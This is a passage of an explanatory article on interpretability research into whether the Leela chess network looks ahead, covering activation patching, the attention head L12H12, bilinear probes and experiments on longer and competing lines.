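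The published averages limit how much of the overall result the mix of puzzles could explain. If the third move's target had no effect in the group with different targets, the other group would need an average fall of about 2.27 to produce the overall 1.88. If that other group made up 47% of the puzzles, as it did before filtering, the overall average would still be about 1.06, nearly twice the 0.55 measured for the other squares in the actual set. The true figure should be higher, since the group with different targets does show an effect. But this calculation corrects only for the share of sacrifices. It does not account for the easy puzzles that the filters removed, or for how the figure for the other squares would change with the mix.

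Cruz also finds that the effect varies within the group with different targets. He labels each puzzle by the squares where its moves land, repeating a digit when a square repeats. The example is a 112 puzzle, because the knight and the pawn land on one square and the rook on another. In a 123 puzzle all three targets differ, and in a 122 puzzle the player's second piece lands where the opponent has just moved, usually to capture. Among puzzles exactly three moves long, patching the third move's target has the largest effect in 112 puzzles, a smaller one in 123 puzzles and the smallest in 122 puzzles.

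For pattern 122, the second and third moves both land on the patched square, yet these puzzles show the weakest effect. This suggests that a square doesn't become important simply because several moves in the line land there. The strength of the effect depends on the kind of tactic, so a single average for "the third move" combines cases that Leela appears to handle differently.

The restriction to hard puzzles limits the result more than the share of sacrifices does. The researchers did not tune the thresholds on their results, but they added the weak network because the results were noisy without it, and Jenner reported that the findings became cleaner immediately. The filter is reasonable, since look-ahead should be easiest to find where simpler methods fail, but it means that the 1.88 figure applies to a selected 2.5% of a collection that was already tactical. Jenner wrote in a comment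 under the post that the mechanisms seemed "much less prevalent in random states" and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. The paper does not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

### A future move or a present threat

Even in the selected puzzles, h4 might matter for reasons unrelated to the rook's later move. White might already attack it, for example, or a piece there could put pressure on the king. The altered pawn might also affect h4 simply because it is on the same file.

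In the interview with Filan, Jenner replied mainly by pointing to the comparison with the other 61 squares. A heuristic that marked attacked squares, or squares near the king or the altered pawn, would usually mark several squares. In the example, h5 and h7 are both closer to h6 than h4 is. If general importance or closeness explained the effect, one of the 61 other squares should often match the effect of the third move's target, and the average of their maxima would be much higher than 0.55.

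The selection of corrupted positions also helps. It removes many crude differences in the current threats by rejecting changes that strongly affect the weak network's output. It also doesn't use the third move's target square, so the procedure doesn't force the effect to appear there. However, the weak network can screen out only the heuristics it has learned. Leela has about 250 times as many parameters and may have learned many more patterns, including some that distinguish the two boards without any look-ahead.

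The example puzzle also provides some evidence against the idea that h4 matters simply because of a present threat. White's own knight on f4 currently blocks the rook on d4 from reaching h4. The list of legal moves that Sandmann and colleagues give for this puzzle confirms that the rook can go only as far as e4 in that direction. The only piece that can move to h4 immediately is a white pawn, and that move had a probability of 0.04% when they passed the layer 10 vectors to the policy head. So if h4 matters because of a move, the rook's later move is a much better candidate than any move available now.

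A more complex heuristic could also explain the result. If Leela has learned the whole tactic as a pattern, as the commenter on Jenner's post suspected, that pattern may require h4 to be available to the rook. Removing the information at h4 would then lower the knight move's probability, just as it did in the experiment. The result would therefore show that Leela needs this information, but not whether a general procedure or a memorised pattern produced it.

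Jenner agreed that Leela probably does not run a fully general algorithm, and placed what it does somewhere between that and simple pattern recognition. He based his claim that Leela uses shared machinery across many kinds of position mainly on the attention-head experiments, which trace how information leaves the third move's square. Patching whole vectors cannot establish whether the machinery is shared. It does show that Leela, whether or not it is only recognizing patterns, keeps crucial information at the square where the later move will land, even when no piece in the line can yet move there.

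## How the third move's square informs the first: an attention head and a probe

Information at h4, where the rook will give mate, can affect the knight move's score only if attention carries it to that move's start or target square. Jenner and colleagues looked for attention heads that do this and found one that often moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. They modelled a probe on this head to predict where the third move will land.

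### One head out of 360

Jenner and colleagues used the same patching method as for single squares, but replaced the output of one attention head at a time. With 24 heads in each of 15 layers, this takes 360 patched runs per puzzle.

One head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other. Layers are numbered from 0, so only two follow layer 12. Vasil Georgiev, one of the paper's authors, was the first to notice this head, and guessed that it moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

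The effect is large for a single head but small compared with that of replacing a square's whole vector. In the kind of three-move puzzle where L12H12 matters most, Cruz measured an average fall of 0.73 in the log odds of the correct move, which roughly halves the odds. Replacing the whole vector at the third move's target after layer 10 lowers the log odds by an average of 1.88 across all puzzles. The effects of separate interventions don't have to add up, but a gap this wide suggests that information also leaves the third move's square by other routes. Jenner and colleagues expect that other heads do similar work.

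The head's position in the network fits the results for squares. The third move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target square dominates after layer 12, so a head in layer 12 that connects the two could produce part of this shift.

### One number out of 4,096

Patching a whole head measures its importance but does not identify the squares it connects, so Jenner and colleagues also examined the head's attention entries. In 29.8% of the puzzles (about 6,700 of 22,500), the largest of the head's 4,096 entries had the first move's target as query and the third move's target as key. In the example puzzle, this entry sets how much information flows from h4 to g6. If the largest entry were random, it would be this one in only five or six puzzles.

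Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time" because it moves information from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. The phrase refers to the order of moves in the game, while the information still travels forward through the network's layers.

A large attention entry is not enough to show that the connection matters. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a blog post by the developer of a software library for interpreting chess networks, discusses the paper and explains that one part of an attention head selects the squares to take information from, while another computes what to take. The entries come from the first part, so the head could give h4 a large weight while taking something from it that the later layers ignore.

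Jenner and colleagues tested the connection by setting the attention entry to zero, which stops L12H12 from moving information from the third move's target square to the first move's. They left the rest of the head unchanged. In over a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to below 18%. The intervention changes one of about 1.5 million attention entries in the network.

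For comparison, they kept that entry and set the head's other 4,095 entries to zero all at once. The effect was much smaller. Jenner also told Filan that removing a randomly chosen head has very little effect.

The comparison with the other 4,095 entries is less lopsided than it looks, because most of them carry information to squares other than the first move's source and target. The policy head computes the move's score from those two squares alone, and only two layers remain after layer 12, so information sent elsewhere has little opportunity to affect the score. But the 4,095 also include the 63 other entries that feed the first move's target directly, and removing all 4,095 still did less damage than removing the one entry from the third move's target.

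The result also depends on a minority of puzzles. In up to nine out of ten, cutting the connection lowers the log odds by 1.5 or less. In those puzzles, Leela may use other heads, may have moved the information before layer 12, or in some cases may not need it.

Zeroing an entry is also a less specific test than patching. In the example, patching replaces only what differs because of the pawn on h6, while zeroing removes everything the head takes from h4, including basic facts such as the square being empty. The ablation shows that Leela relies on the connection between the two squares, but the claim that this connection carries information about the rook's later move also depends on the other experiments.

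Ablating L12H12 also lowers the value head's log odds of winning, by 0.49 on average, and Jenner and colleagues judge L12H12 to be as important for the value as for the policy. The value head takes in all 64 vectors, including the one at the third move's target, so it could get the information from there directly if the information only had to reach the output. Since the connection still matters, the last two layers probably use the information after it reaches the first move's target. The value head also depends heavily on L14H3, a head in the last layer that does not stand out for the policy.

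### When the opponent replies on another square

In the example, the knight and the pawn that captures it both land on g6. Information that travels from h4 to g6 could therefore concern Black's reply rather than White's first move. The first two moves share a target square in 83% of the puzzles, so Jenner and colleagues repeated the experiment on only the others.

On these puzzles, the comparison reverses, and zeroing the other 4,095 entries of L12H12 has a stronger effect than zeroing the one from the third move's target to the first move's. Zeroing those 4,095 entries also has a larger effect here than in the full set, while all the other ablations in the paper have smaller effects here. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may do something different in such puzzles.

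Whatever that function is, it seems less important. Where the targets differ, the largest average effect from patching a single head is about 0.15, compared with more than 0.4 where they coincide.

The researchers also used these puzzles to test the alternative explanation about Black's reply. They zeroed the entry that takes information from the third move's target to the second move's target, and the effect was even smaller than for the first move's target. This suggests that the first move matters rather than Black's reply, but the evidence is weak because the two targets can only be told apart in puzzles where L12H12 moves little of this information.

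The exception also affects how common the mechanism is likely to be. Suppose the single entry had a large effect in exactly 10% of the filtered puzzles, all of them puzzles where the first two moves share a target. That would be 12% of the same-target puzzles. Same-target puzzles make up 47% of the original Lichess collection, so the effect would appear in about 6% of all puzzles there. The share would probably be lower still, because the original collection also contains the many easy puzzles that the filters removed.

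Cruz's finer grouping narrows the head's role further. Among puzzles exactly three moves long, the 0.73 figure comes from pattern 112, in which the opponent captures on the first move's target square and the third move lands elsewhere. In patterns 122 and 123, where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, patching any single head has little effect.

Pattern 123 is the more puzzling of these because patching the vector at the third move's target does have an effect in that pattern, so the information must still reach the first move's squares. Several heads may each move part of it, with effects too weak to stand out when each head is patched alone.

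In pattern 111, all three moves land on the same square, so no information has to move from the third move's target to the first's. L12H12 plays a weaker role in these puzzles, and two heads in layer 11, L11H10 and L11H13, have larger effects.

Cruz also split the 112 puzzles by whether the line ends in mate and found that the connection from the third move's target square to the first move's matters more when it does. The example puzzle, with a sacrifice on g6 and a mate on h4, is therefore the type in which L12H12 is most important. Cruz found that other heads, such as L12H17, matter mainly in longer lines.

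L12H12 gives some support to Jenner's view that Leela uses shared machinery across many kinds of position. It applies the same weights to every pair of squares, and it makes the same connection in thousands of puzzles involving different squares. If Leela had memorised a separate rule for each tactic, it would not need such a head. However, a fully general look-ahead procedure would have no obvious reason to depend on whether the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The head looks like a reusable part that Leela applies to a fairly broad family of tactics, mainly sacrifices that lead to mate.

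### What leaves the third move's square

To evaluate the rook's move to h4 as good, Leela also has to compute what the rook would do from there. Jenner and colleagues looked through attention patterns in random positions and found heads that could help with this. The attention of 22 heads follows knight moves, that of 27 follows bishop moves and that of 29 follows rook moves. These "piece-movement heads" make up more than a fifth of the network's 360 heads and are spread fairly evenly across all 15 layers.

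The other pieces are harder to study. Jenner and colleagues found at most a handful of queen heads, and suspect that Leela handles the queen mainly by combining rook and bishop heads. Separate heads seem to cover a pawn's ordinary moves and its captures. Kings rarely make the first move in these puzzles, so there were too few examples to study king heads.

A rook head can move information from h4 to h8 because the two squares are a rook's move apart. Leela could use this connection to represent that a rook on h4 would attack the king. Jenner and colleagues tested the idea by zeroing the entries that carry information out of the third move's target, but only in heads that match the piece making the third move. In each of these heads, they kept the entry that connects the target to the square where the piece now stands. Leela could then still represent the third move itself but would have trouble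 representing its consequences.

The experiment used only puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move, so that the third move had further consequences to work out. This excludes the example puzzle, in which the third move is mate. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the same square in heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

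The first of these controls is the more informative, because the damage from cutting the connections of the third move's target depends on which piece will move there. If the target were simply an important square, cutting its connections in bishop heads should do about as much harm as in rook heads.

The 60% is not directly comparable with the 10% for L12H12. The ablation behind the 60% removes 63 entries from every matching head, or between 1,386 and 1,827 across the whole network. It also cuts the connection to the first move's target, so some of the effect could come from blocking information from reaching the first move rather than from hiding the consequences of the third. Jenner and colleagues add that piece-movement heads probably have many simpler uses unrelated to look-ahead.

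*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* describes similar ablations in a 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, another network with one token per square. At the highest skill setting, a head that attends along knight moves and a more diffuse head two layers deeper together account for 30% of the heads' total effect on knight forks.

### The attention score as a bilinear form

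L12H12 often gives its largest attention weight to the third move's target square, so the vectors it works with must contain information that distinguishes that square from the other 63. Jenner and colleagues used this fact to design their probe.

An attention head computes the query and key vectors of each square with two fixed matrices, Q and K. In Leela, each has 32 rows and 768 columns. If h(i) is the vector of square i as it enters the layer, then

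q(i) = Q h(i) and k(j) = K h(j)

and the part of the attention score that comes from their dot product is, apart from the division by √32,

q(i) · k(j) = h(i)ᵀ QᵀK h(j)

where ᵀ marks a transpose. This is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other stays fixed. It measures how well the two vectors match, by a standard that the matrix QᵀK defines. That matrix has 768 rows and 768 columns, but because it passes through only 32 dimensions, its rank is at most 32.

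With g6 as the query and h4 as the key, the score is h(g6)ᵀ QᵀK h(h4), using the vectors after layer 11. Jenner and colleagues describe the connection in this direction, with the first move's target attending to the third move's. But their formula, in both the preprint and the final version, reverses the two vectors, which would make h4 the query. Because Q and K are different matrices, swapping the squares generally changes the score. The experiments fit the description in words rather than the formula, since a query square receives information and a key square supplies it.

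### A probe built like the head

The project's first idea was to probe for entire future positions. Jenner described the problems with this in the post about the paper. A simple probe can only find information that has roughly the same form as its training labels, and there are many ways to describe a future board. Several future boards may also be plausible at once. Predicting the squares of one particular move avoids most of these problems.

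To predict the third move, the researchers trained a new bilinear form with the same structure as L12H12's attention score. They didn't use the score itself because Leela's training did not optimise the head for this prediction. The probe works in two steps.

The first step starts from the first move's target, t₁, and gives each of the 64 squares y a score:

score(y) = V h(t₁) · U h(y) + c

Here U and V are learned matrices the same size as the head's, and c is a learned constant. The softmax function turns the 64 scores into probabilities, and the probe predicts that the most probable square is the third move's target, t₃. In the example, V turns the vector at g6 into 32 numbers, U does the same for the vector at every square, and the probe is correct if h4 gets the highest score.

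V therefore acts as the query matrix and U as the key matrix. Jenner and colleagues write the candidate square first in this formula too, but the order does not matter here, because a dot product has the same value either way round and training determines both matrices. The constant c does not affect the prediction, since adding the same number to all 64 scores leaves the softmax unchanged.

The second step looks for the third move's source square, s₃, starting from its target. It uses the same kind of formula with its own matrices:

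score(y) = V′ h(t₃) · U′ h(y) + c′

In the example, the second step starts from h4 and should pick out d4, where the rook now stands. The researchers trained the two steps separately and gave the second step the true target, t₃, during training. In testing, it has to use the first step's prediction instead, so if the predicted target is wrong, the predicted source is usually wrong too.

The probe's form limits how much of the answer it can compute itself. For each candidate square, it compares only two vectors, and it applies the same matrices to every candidate. It also leaves out smolgen's bias, which can draw on the whole board in Leela's real attention scores. Each step has 49,152 weights in its two matrices. A larger probe might be more accurate by computing more of the answer itself, which would make the result harder to interpret.

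Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe on the vectors after each layer. They trained on 70% of the puzzles, about 15,750, and tested on the rest. The matrices had rank 32 to match Leela's heads, but other ranks and training settings worked about equally well.

The accuracy for the third move's target mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks at 92% (± 1) after layer 12. The same kind of probe, trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters, reaches only 15% (± 2). A random guess among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time.

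### What the 92% measures

The 92% applies to the square where the third move lands. The paper's abstract describes the probe as predicting the best move two turns ahead with this accuracy, but the results by layer are for the target square only. To predict the full move, the second step must also find the correct source square, so accuracy for the full move cannot exceed 92%.

The 92% accuracy also depends on the choice of puzzles, whose forced lines give the third move a single correct answer. Without forced lines, even a perfect account of what Leela represents could not reach such high accuracy. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, or how often it could foresee its own next move in a game.

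The probe also receives the first move's target square. This is legitimate because Leela solves all of these puzzles, so the square can be taken from its policy output. But it is a substantial hint, since someone who knows that the solution starts with a piece landing on g6 has a much easier task than someone who has only the board.

The hint also makes it harder to compare layers. The policy output comes from the end of the network, so a probe on an early layer receives information that the network may not have computed yet. Even if such a probe predicts the third move's target, Leela may not have computed the whole line by that layer. But the probe on the random network receives the same hint, so the hint alone cannot explain the difference between 15% and 92%.

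The random network's vectors still contain the pieces and the positional codes, though in a scrambled form. The probe can reach 15% accuracy by using this information along with the first move's target and regularities in the puzzles. The rest of the accuracy must come from something Leela learned in training.

The probe may be reading something other than a representation of the third move. A trained network could also compute facts about the present position, such as which squares near the king are weak, and encode them in a form that lets the probe easily work out the third move. Comparison with the random network can't rule this out, because that network contains no such facts. The probe's accuracy rises through the layers, which shows that Leela's computation makes the third move easier to extract. Jenner described this to Filan as encouraging, but facts about the present position could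 also become clearer from layer to layer.

There is also some doubt about where the information is, because the probe compares the vectors of two squares and either could contain the decisive part. If the vector at g6 already represents that the rook will go to h4, the vector at h4 only has to identify itself as h4, which the positional code makes possible from the start. This is a realistic possibility because the probe is most accurate right after layer 12, in which L12H12 often moves information from the third move's target to the first move's. The probe shows that the two vectors together reveal the third move's target. Patching single squares gives better evidence that the information is at the target itself, at least in the middle layers.

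The probe also does not show that Leela uses the information the probe finds. Jenner told Filan that removing the probe's direction from the activations often harms Leela's play, but that random changes to the activations have similarly large effects. The team had not shown that adding a vector from the probe could make Leela choose a different move.

The probe adds evidence that Leela stores the third move's target in a common format. One pair of matrices, trained on some puzzles, finds the target in thousands of others, with different pieces and different squares. If Leela stored the continuation of each tactic in its own way, a single form of rank 32 would be unlikely to work for nearly all of them. Jenner considered this a more debatable argument for shared machinery than the one from the attention heads, and Leela could compute the target in many different ways and still store it in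 a common format.

Leela solves every puzzle in the set, so the labels are the same whether they stand for the third move it would play or the objectively best one. The two moves can differ only in puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Sandmann and colleagues later applied the probe to puzzles in which Leela favours the right move at an intermediate layer and then drops it.

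## Lines of five and seven moves, and rival lines

The experiments described so far stop at the third move and follow one line. Cruz used the same methods to test whether Leela also relies on information about the player's fifth and seventh moves, and whether it represents two competing lines at once. Leela often relies on information at the fifth move's target square, but the methods can barely detect an effect for the seventh. In positions with two good first moves, Leela appears to use information about the later moves of both lines.

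### Labelling longer lines

Cruz's labels, such as 112 for the example puzzle, have one digit per move, and moves to the same square get the same digit. The labels don't show which piece moves or where on the board the line takes place.

The same system works for longer lines. In an 11223 puzzle, the player moves to one square and the opponent then moves there too, usually by capturing. The same happens on a second square, and the player makes the fifth move of the line to a third. A typical case would be two sacrifices in a row followed by the move they prepared.

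Averaging over all puzzles hides the differences between these types. In most of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, the first two moves share a target, so the overall average mostly reflects those puzzles. Splitting the puzzles by the first two moves alone also mixes longer lines with shorter ones, since an 11234 puzzle then counts as a 112 puzzle. An overall average would be even harder to interpret for the fifth move, because in an 11231 puzzle that move returns to the first move's square, which matters regardless of the fifth move because Leela uses the square's vector to score the first move.

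Separating the puzzles by type leaves fewer in each group. In theory, there are five possible labels for three moves, 52 for five moves and 877 for seven. Many of these can hardly occur in a game. In a 121 puzzle, for example, the player would usually have to move onto a square that their own piece still occupies. Even so, the puzzles are spread over many small groups, and Cruz reported patching results only for groups of at least 50.

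### The fifth and seventh moves

To study the fifth move, Cruz used the longer lines among the roughly 22,000 puzzles from the earlier study. Patching the fifth move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct first move in most groups. The effect is strong in 11223 puzzles, moderate in 11234 puzzles and barely visible in 11233 puzzles. Cruz published these results as curves over the layers, without a table of averages, so the ranking of the groups is clearer than the exact size of each effect.

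All three types begin the same way. The player moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the player moves to a new square. They differ in what follows:

- In 11223, the opponent captures again on the player's new square, and the fifth move lands elsewhere.
- In 11234, the opponent moves to an unrelated square, and the fifth move lands on yet another.
- In 11233, the opponent moves to an unrelated square, and the fifth move lands on that same square, usually to capture.

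Cruz does not explain why patching has so little effect for the last type. One possibility is that capturing a piece that has just arrived is often an obvious move, so Leela needs to store little about it in advance. Another is that the altered pawn or piece already spoils the third move in most 11233 puzzles. The vector at the fifth move's target may then hardly differ between the boards, so patching it would change little even if Leela represents that move.

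For lines of seven moves, Cruz selected a new set of about 2,200 puzzles from the four million in the Lichess database. In each puzzle, the seventh move lands on a different square from the player's earlier moves. Such puzzles are scarce, so he relaxed the filters. The weak network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and it no longer had to give the opponent's reply a high probability.

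Patching the seventh move's target has a small but measurable effect in most groups. Cruz also trained probes on 1123456 puzzles, in which every move after the opponent's first capture lands on a new square. The probes become less accurate with each further move by the player. For the seventh move, their accuracy is low and only slightly better than that of the same probe on a network with random parameters.

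The probes' accuracy rises through most of the network, then drops sharply at the last layer. Cruz attributes the drop to the output heads, which rely more on the next move than on later ones. By that point, a separate record of where a piece will land six moves later is of little use.

The weak result for the seventh move doesn't establish how far ahead Leela can look. For the seven-move set, Cruz required Leela to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but he lists no such condition for the fifth and seventh. Leela might therefore give a higher probability to a different seventh move even after the first six had been played. In those puzzles, the probe would be tested on a move that we have no reason to expect Leela to represent. The looser filters also let in easier puzzles, which Leela may be able to solve without looking so far ahead.

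### One rule at several depths

The order of 11223, 11234 and 11233 matches that of the three-move types 112, 123 and 122, from strongest to weakest. Cruz proposed a rule that covers both depths. It looks at one of the player's later moves together with the two moves before it, and writes the three target squares as letters, with a different letter for each square:

- **AAC:** the opponent lands on the player's square, and the player then moves elsewhere. The effect at C is strongest.
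- **ABC:** all three moves land on different squares. The effect at C is weaker.
- **ACC:** the player lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The effect at C is weakest.

The rule can be checked by comparing puzzles that differ only in their last moves. The table lists the groups Cruz compared.

| Last three moves | Third move | Fifth move | Seventh move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | 112 | 11112, 11223, 12334 | 1123334, 1123445 |
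| ABC | 123 | 11123, 11234, 12345 | 1123345, 1123456 |
| ACC | 122 | 11122, 11233, 12344 | 1123344, 1123455 |

At the fifth move, all three families follow the order AAC, ABC, ACC. If the order within each family were random, all three would match the three-move order one time in 216. But Cruz formed the rule by looking at these same results, so they are not an independent test of it.

The rule holds only partly at the seventh move. The ACC groups still show the weakest effects, but AAC and ABC are about equal, and the comparison works only between groups with the same opening moves. The effects are so small that the methods may be unable to distinguish AAC from ABC.

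Cruz also checked the rule on moves in the middle of a line. In lines of five moves, for example, the third move's target matters more in 11234 than in 12345 puzzles, as the rule predicts. But it matters about equally in 11223, 12223 and 12334 puzzles, although the rule predicts differences among them.

The third and fifth moves depend on the same pattern of captures, which there would be little reason to expect if Leela had learned a separate heuristic for each distance into the future. Cruz concludes that Leela applies general mechanisms that respond to the pattern whether it appears in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. The evidence is good for the third and fifth moves but thin for the seventh.

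### The heads that carry later moves

L12H12, the head that often carries information from the third move's target to the first's in three-move puzzles, plays a similar role in longer lines. Cruz zeroed single attention entries to find out which connections matter. In 11223 puzzles, the head carries information from the fifth move's target to the third's and also directly to the first's. It also carries information directly from the fifth move's target to the first's in 11112 puzzles and, to a lesser extent, in 11234 puzzles. In three groups of seven-move puzzles (1111234, 1123334 and 1123456), it has a small role in carrying information from the seventh move's target to the first's.

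If a line contains the AAC pattern more than once, the later occurrence often takes precedence. An 11223 puzzle has the pattern in moves 1 to 3 and again in moves 3 to 5, and in these puzzles the connection from the third move's target to the first move's target is unusually weak.

L12H12, which connects the fifth move's target to the third's, is in layer 12, so another head has to carry the information to the first move's squares in layer 13 or 14 before it can affect that move's score. L13H3 could do this. Cruz found that it moves information from the third move's target to the first's in several types of five-move puzzle, including 11223. However, Cruz did not test whether the two heads work in sequence, and L13H3 has a smaller effect than L12H12.

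Another head in layer 12, L12H17, matters mainly in longer lines. Like L12H12, it moves information from the third move's target to the first move's target, and it moves almost nothing else. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in mate, and L12H17 matters more when it does not.

| Head | Where its effect is clearest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| L12H12 | AAC patterns, and less strongly ABC | Mainly mates |
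| L12H17 | Five-move lines that open with a capture on the first move's square and whose fourth and fifth moves land on different squares | Mainly lines without mate |
| L13H3 | Five-move lines with the same opening, whose fourth move shares a square with the third or fifth | No clear division reported |
| L11H10, L11H13 | Lines with most moves on one square, such as 111 and 11112 | No clear division reported |

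L12H17 is especially important when the fifth move returns to the first move's square. In those lines, Leela relies on it more than on L12H12. The two heads in layer 11 are harder to interpret. Patching their whole output affects the first move's score, but cutting their connections between the squares of the line has very little effect. Their contribution may pass through squares outside the line, or through many weak connections that matter only together.

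This division of labour has many exceptions. Patching L12H17 has a strong effect in 11222 and 12223 puzzles, but neither type fits the role the table gives for it. According to Cruz's rule, L12H12 should mainly carry information from the fifth move's target in 12334 puzzles, but it carries information from the third move's target. In 12344 puzzles, it seems to do something else entirely. In 12233 and 12234 puzzles, no single head stands out. The heads have recognisable tendencies, but the rule does not yet predict which connection Leela will use in a new type of puzzle.

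### Two first moves of about equal strength

All of these experiments follow one line, so they cannot show whether Leela represents alternatives. Cruz therefore looked for positions in which Leela was undecided between two first moves. The conditions were strict:

- Leela gives each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After either first move, Leela gives one reply at least 70%, and after that reply, one third move at least 70%.
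- One of the lines is the puzzle's solution, which is three moves long and does not end in mate.
- The first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares.

The weak network also had to miss the solution and give the reply a high probability. Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 met all the conditions. For each one, Cruz looked for a corrupted position in which both first moves remained legal but Leela gave them much lower probabilities. A change that spoiled only one line would have made the two lines hard to compare.

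The label for such a position joins the labels of its two lines, A and B. In a 123425 position, line A's moves land on squares 1, 2 and 3, and line B's on squares 4, 2 and 5, so the opponent's reply lands on the same square in both. Cruz patched each square as before, but measured the effect on the first move of each line.

Patching the target of the first move in either line, A or B, consistently raises the odds of the other line's first move. This is unsurprising, because the patch damages the score of that move's main competitor. More interestingly, patching the target of either line's third move often raises the odds of the other line's first move too.

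Leela therefore seems to hold information about how each line continues and to use it when choosing between them. Unlike in the one-line experiments, damage at a specific square here makes a specific good move more likely, which is harder to explain by general disruption.

When both lines have the AAC pattern, L12H12 carries information from A's third move to A's first and from B's third move to B's first, but no significant information between the lines. The patching effects are also strongest in the types of position where this head matters most. Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in the newer BT4 network, where the features behind the two leading moves overlap by only about 7%.

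### Does Leela compare the lines?

The experiment with two lines provides evidence, which the earlier work lacked, that Leela looks ahead along more than one line. Search would also require Leela to compare the lines. The experiment does not show that Leela does this, because the softmax would produce the same result without a comparison.

If z(A) is the score of A's first move, its log odds are

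log odds(A) = z(A) − log(e^z(B) + e^z(C) + …)

where B is the rival first move and C and the rest are all the other legal moves. If patching the target of B's third move lowers z(B), the sum becomes smaller and the log odds of A rise, even though z(A) has not changed. Suppose A and B each start at 45% and the other moves share 10%. If z(B) falls by 1, A rises to about 63%.

Leela could therefore score each first move by its own continuation, without using one line to judge the other. A network that scored moves by simple rules of thumb would also pass its scores through the softmax. Measuring z(A) directly would be a better test, because a rise when the patch damaged line B would show that information about B was affecting A's score before the softmax. Cruz reports changes in log odds, which combine both effects.

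Jenner described a more direct test to Filan, though the team tried it on only a few puzzles and never published it. Each puzzle had two possible first moves that could start very similar mating sequences. Leela's evaluation of the position stayed high when the researchers disrupted one of these moves, but when they disrupted both, it fell by more than the two separate effects combined. Jenner compared this to a logical "or", or to a maximum, since either move would be enough to win.

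This suggests that Leela may be searching, since a search takes the maximum over lines when it is the player's turn. But simply adding two separate contributions to the winning score could look similar. If each mate added 4 to the log odds of winning, starting from 0, Leela would put the chance of a win at 99.97% with both mates available, 98% with one and 50% with neither, so its evaluation would hardly change until both were gone. The team did not extend the test because they had no easy way to find many suitable puzzles automatically.

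Cruz ran into the same difficulty with mates. He found no Lichess puzzles of type 112 in which Leela's top two moves both led to mate on the third move, so he made some by hand. In these positions, L12H12 connects the third move to the first within each line, but it also connects the third move of one line to the first move of the other. Cruz suggests that this reflects a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. It could also mean that the head responds to squares where mate is possible, regardless of which first move leads to which mate. Leela did not always choose a mate even in simple versions of these positions, which makes Cruz's interpretation harder to accept.

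### The opponent's replies

A search also has to consider the opponent's moves. In Cruz's longer lines, patching the fourth move's target has no more direct effect than patching the second move's target, unless the player also lands on that square. His probes on 12345 puzzles still predict both of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, which generally peaks at layer 13.

The fourth move is harder for the probe to predict than the fifth, although it comes earlier. Cruz suggests that Leela may represent the opponent's moves less directly than the player's own. The choice of puzzles could also contribute. The filters ensure that the opponent's first reply is obvious, but Cruz lists no such condition for the fourth move. If the opponent has two reasonable replies there, the probe has to predict which one is in the solution.

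The probe on the random network also predicts the second move notably better than later moves, so more of the Leela probe's success on that move may come from the visible position rather than from anything Leela computed. The two-line experiment does not fill this gap, because it leaves only one likely reply to each first move. No experiment here tests whether Leela weighs several replies and expects the one worst for the player.

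### Small groups and pattern matching

The two-line results come from few positions. Cruz plots four types, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 positions, which together make up 267 of the 609. In about half to two-thirds of the positions, Leela clearly prefers one of the first moves, despite the minimum of 30% for each. Cruz thinks this may explain why some effects are small. The results differ between the four types, but with groups this small it is hard to tell whether the differences are real or due to chance.

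Even with larger groups, patching could not show how Leela arrives at the information it uses. Cruz writes that his experiments cannot determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A learned pattern could cover five moves, including two sacrifices, and two such patterns could be active in the same position and support different moves.

Cruz suggests testing Leela on positions unlike those in its training data, or on chess with slightly different rules. A pattern tied to familiar positions should fail more often in these tests than a procedure that works out each continuation. Results under changed rules would be difficult to interpret, though, because Leela learned how the pieces move from ordinary chess and would use the old rules even if it planned every line.

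## Positions where the right move is represented but not played

The experiments so far don't settle whether Leela calculates a line of moves or recognises an elaborate pattern. A reader of the 2024 post by Jenner and colleagues argued for pattern recognition, and later cited Leela's low confidence in mates as evidence that it does not calculate. But Sandmann and colleagues have since found 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranks first at an intermediate layer and Leela plays something else. In most of those they could test, Leela still relied on information about the later moves of the winning line. So when Leela misses a move, that is poor evidence that it never represented the move.

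### Patterns that span several moves

The critic argued that a network could learn the knight jump to g6 as a rule of thumb and gradually add exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check. This pattern would also depend on whether the rook can use h4, so the critic concluded that the patching experiments cannot separate the two explanations, even in principle. Both explanations require the same information and differ only in how the network arrived at it.

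The difference should show in unfamiliar positions. If no bishop had ever blocked this mate in training, a network that followed the line would still detect the block, while one that relied on the pattern would miss it. As a thought experiment, the critic proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced mate, with one tactic removed from the mate examples only. A network that looks ahead could still detect the mate by following its own predicted moves. Jenner expected a network to pass this test for a narrow tactic but was less sure about a broad class, such as all mates on the back rank.

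Jenner's main objection was that pattern recognition gradually becomes look-ahead as a learned rule gets broader. A network might learn that a bishop can block a rook's mate, and the rule might cover only h4, the whole h-file, or every file. It might also apply when the rook traps a queen instead of a king. The critic thought breadth was irrelevant, because looking ahead lets a player be certain of a combination that resembles nothing they have seen before.

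There is some evidence about unfamiliar positions from a different network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) analyses a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays ordinary chess at an Elo rating of 2750, but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. The critic would expect a drop like this. However, that network learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of self-play, and it could lose strength by misjudging unusual positions even if it calculated well.

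### A test on composed problems

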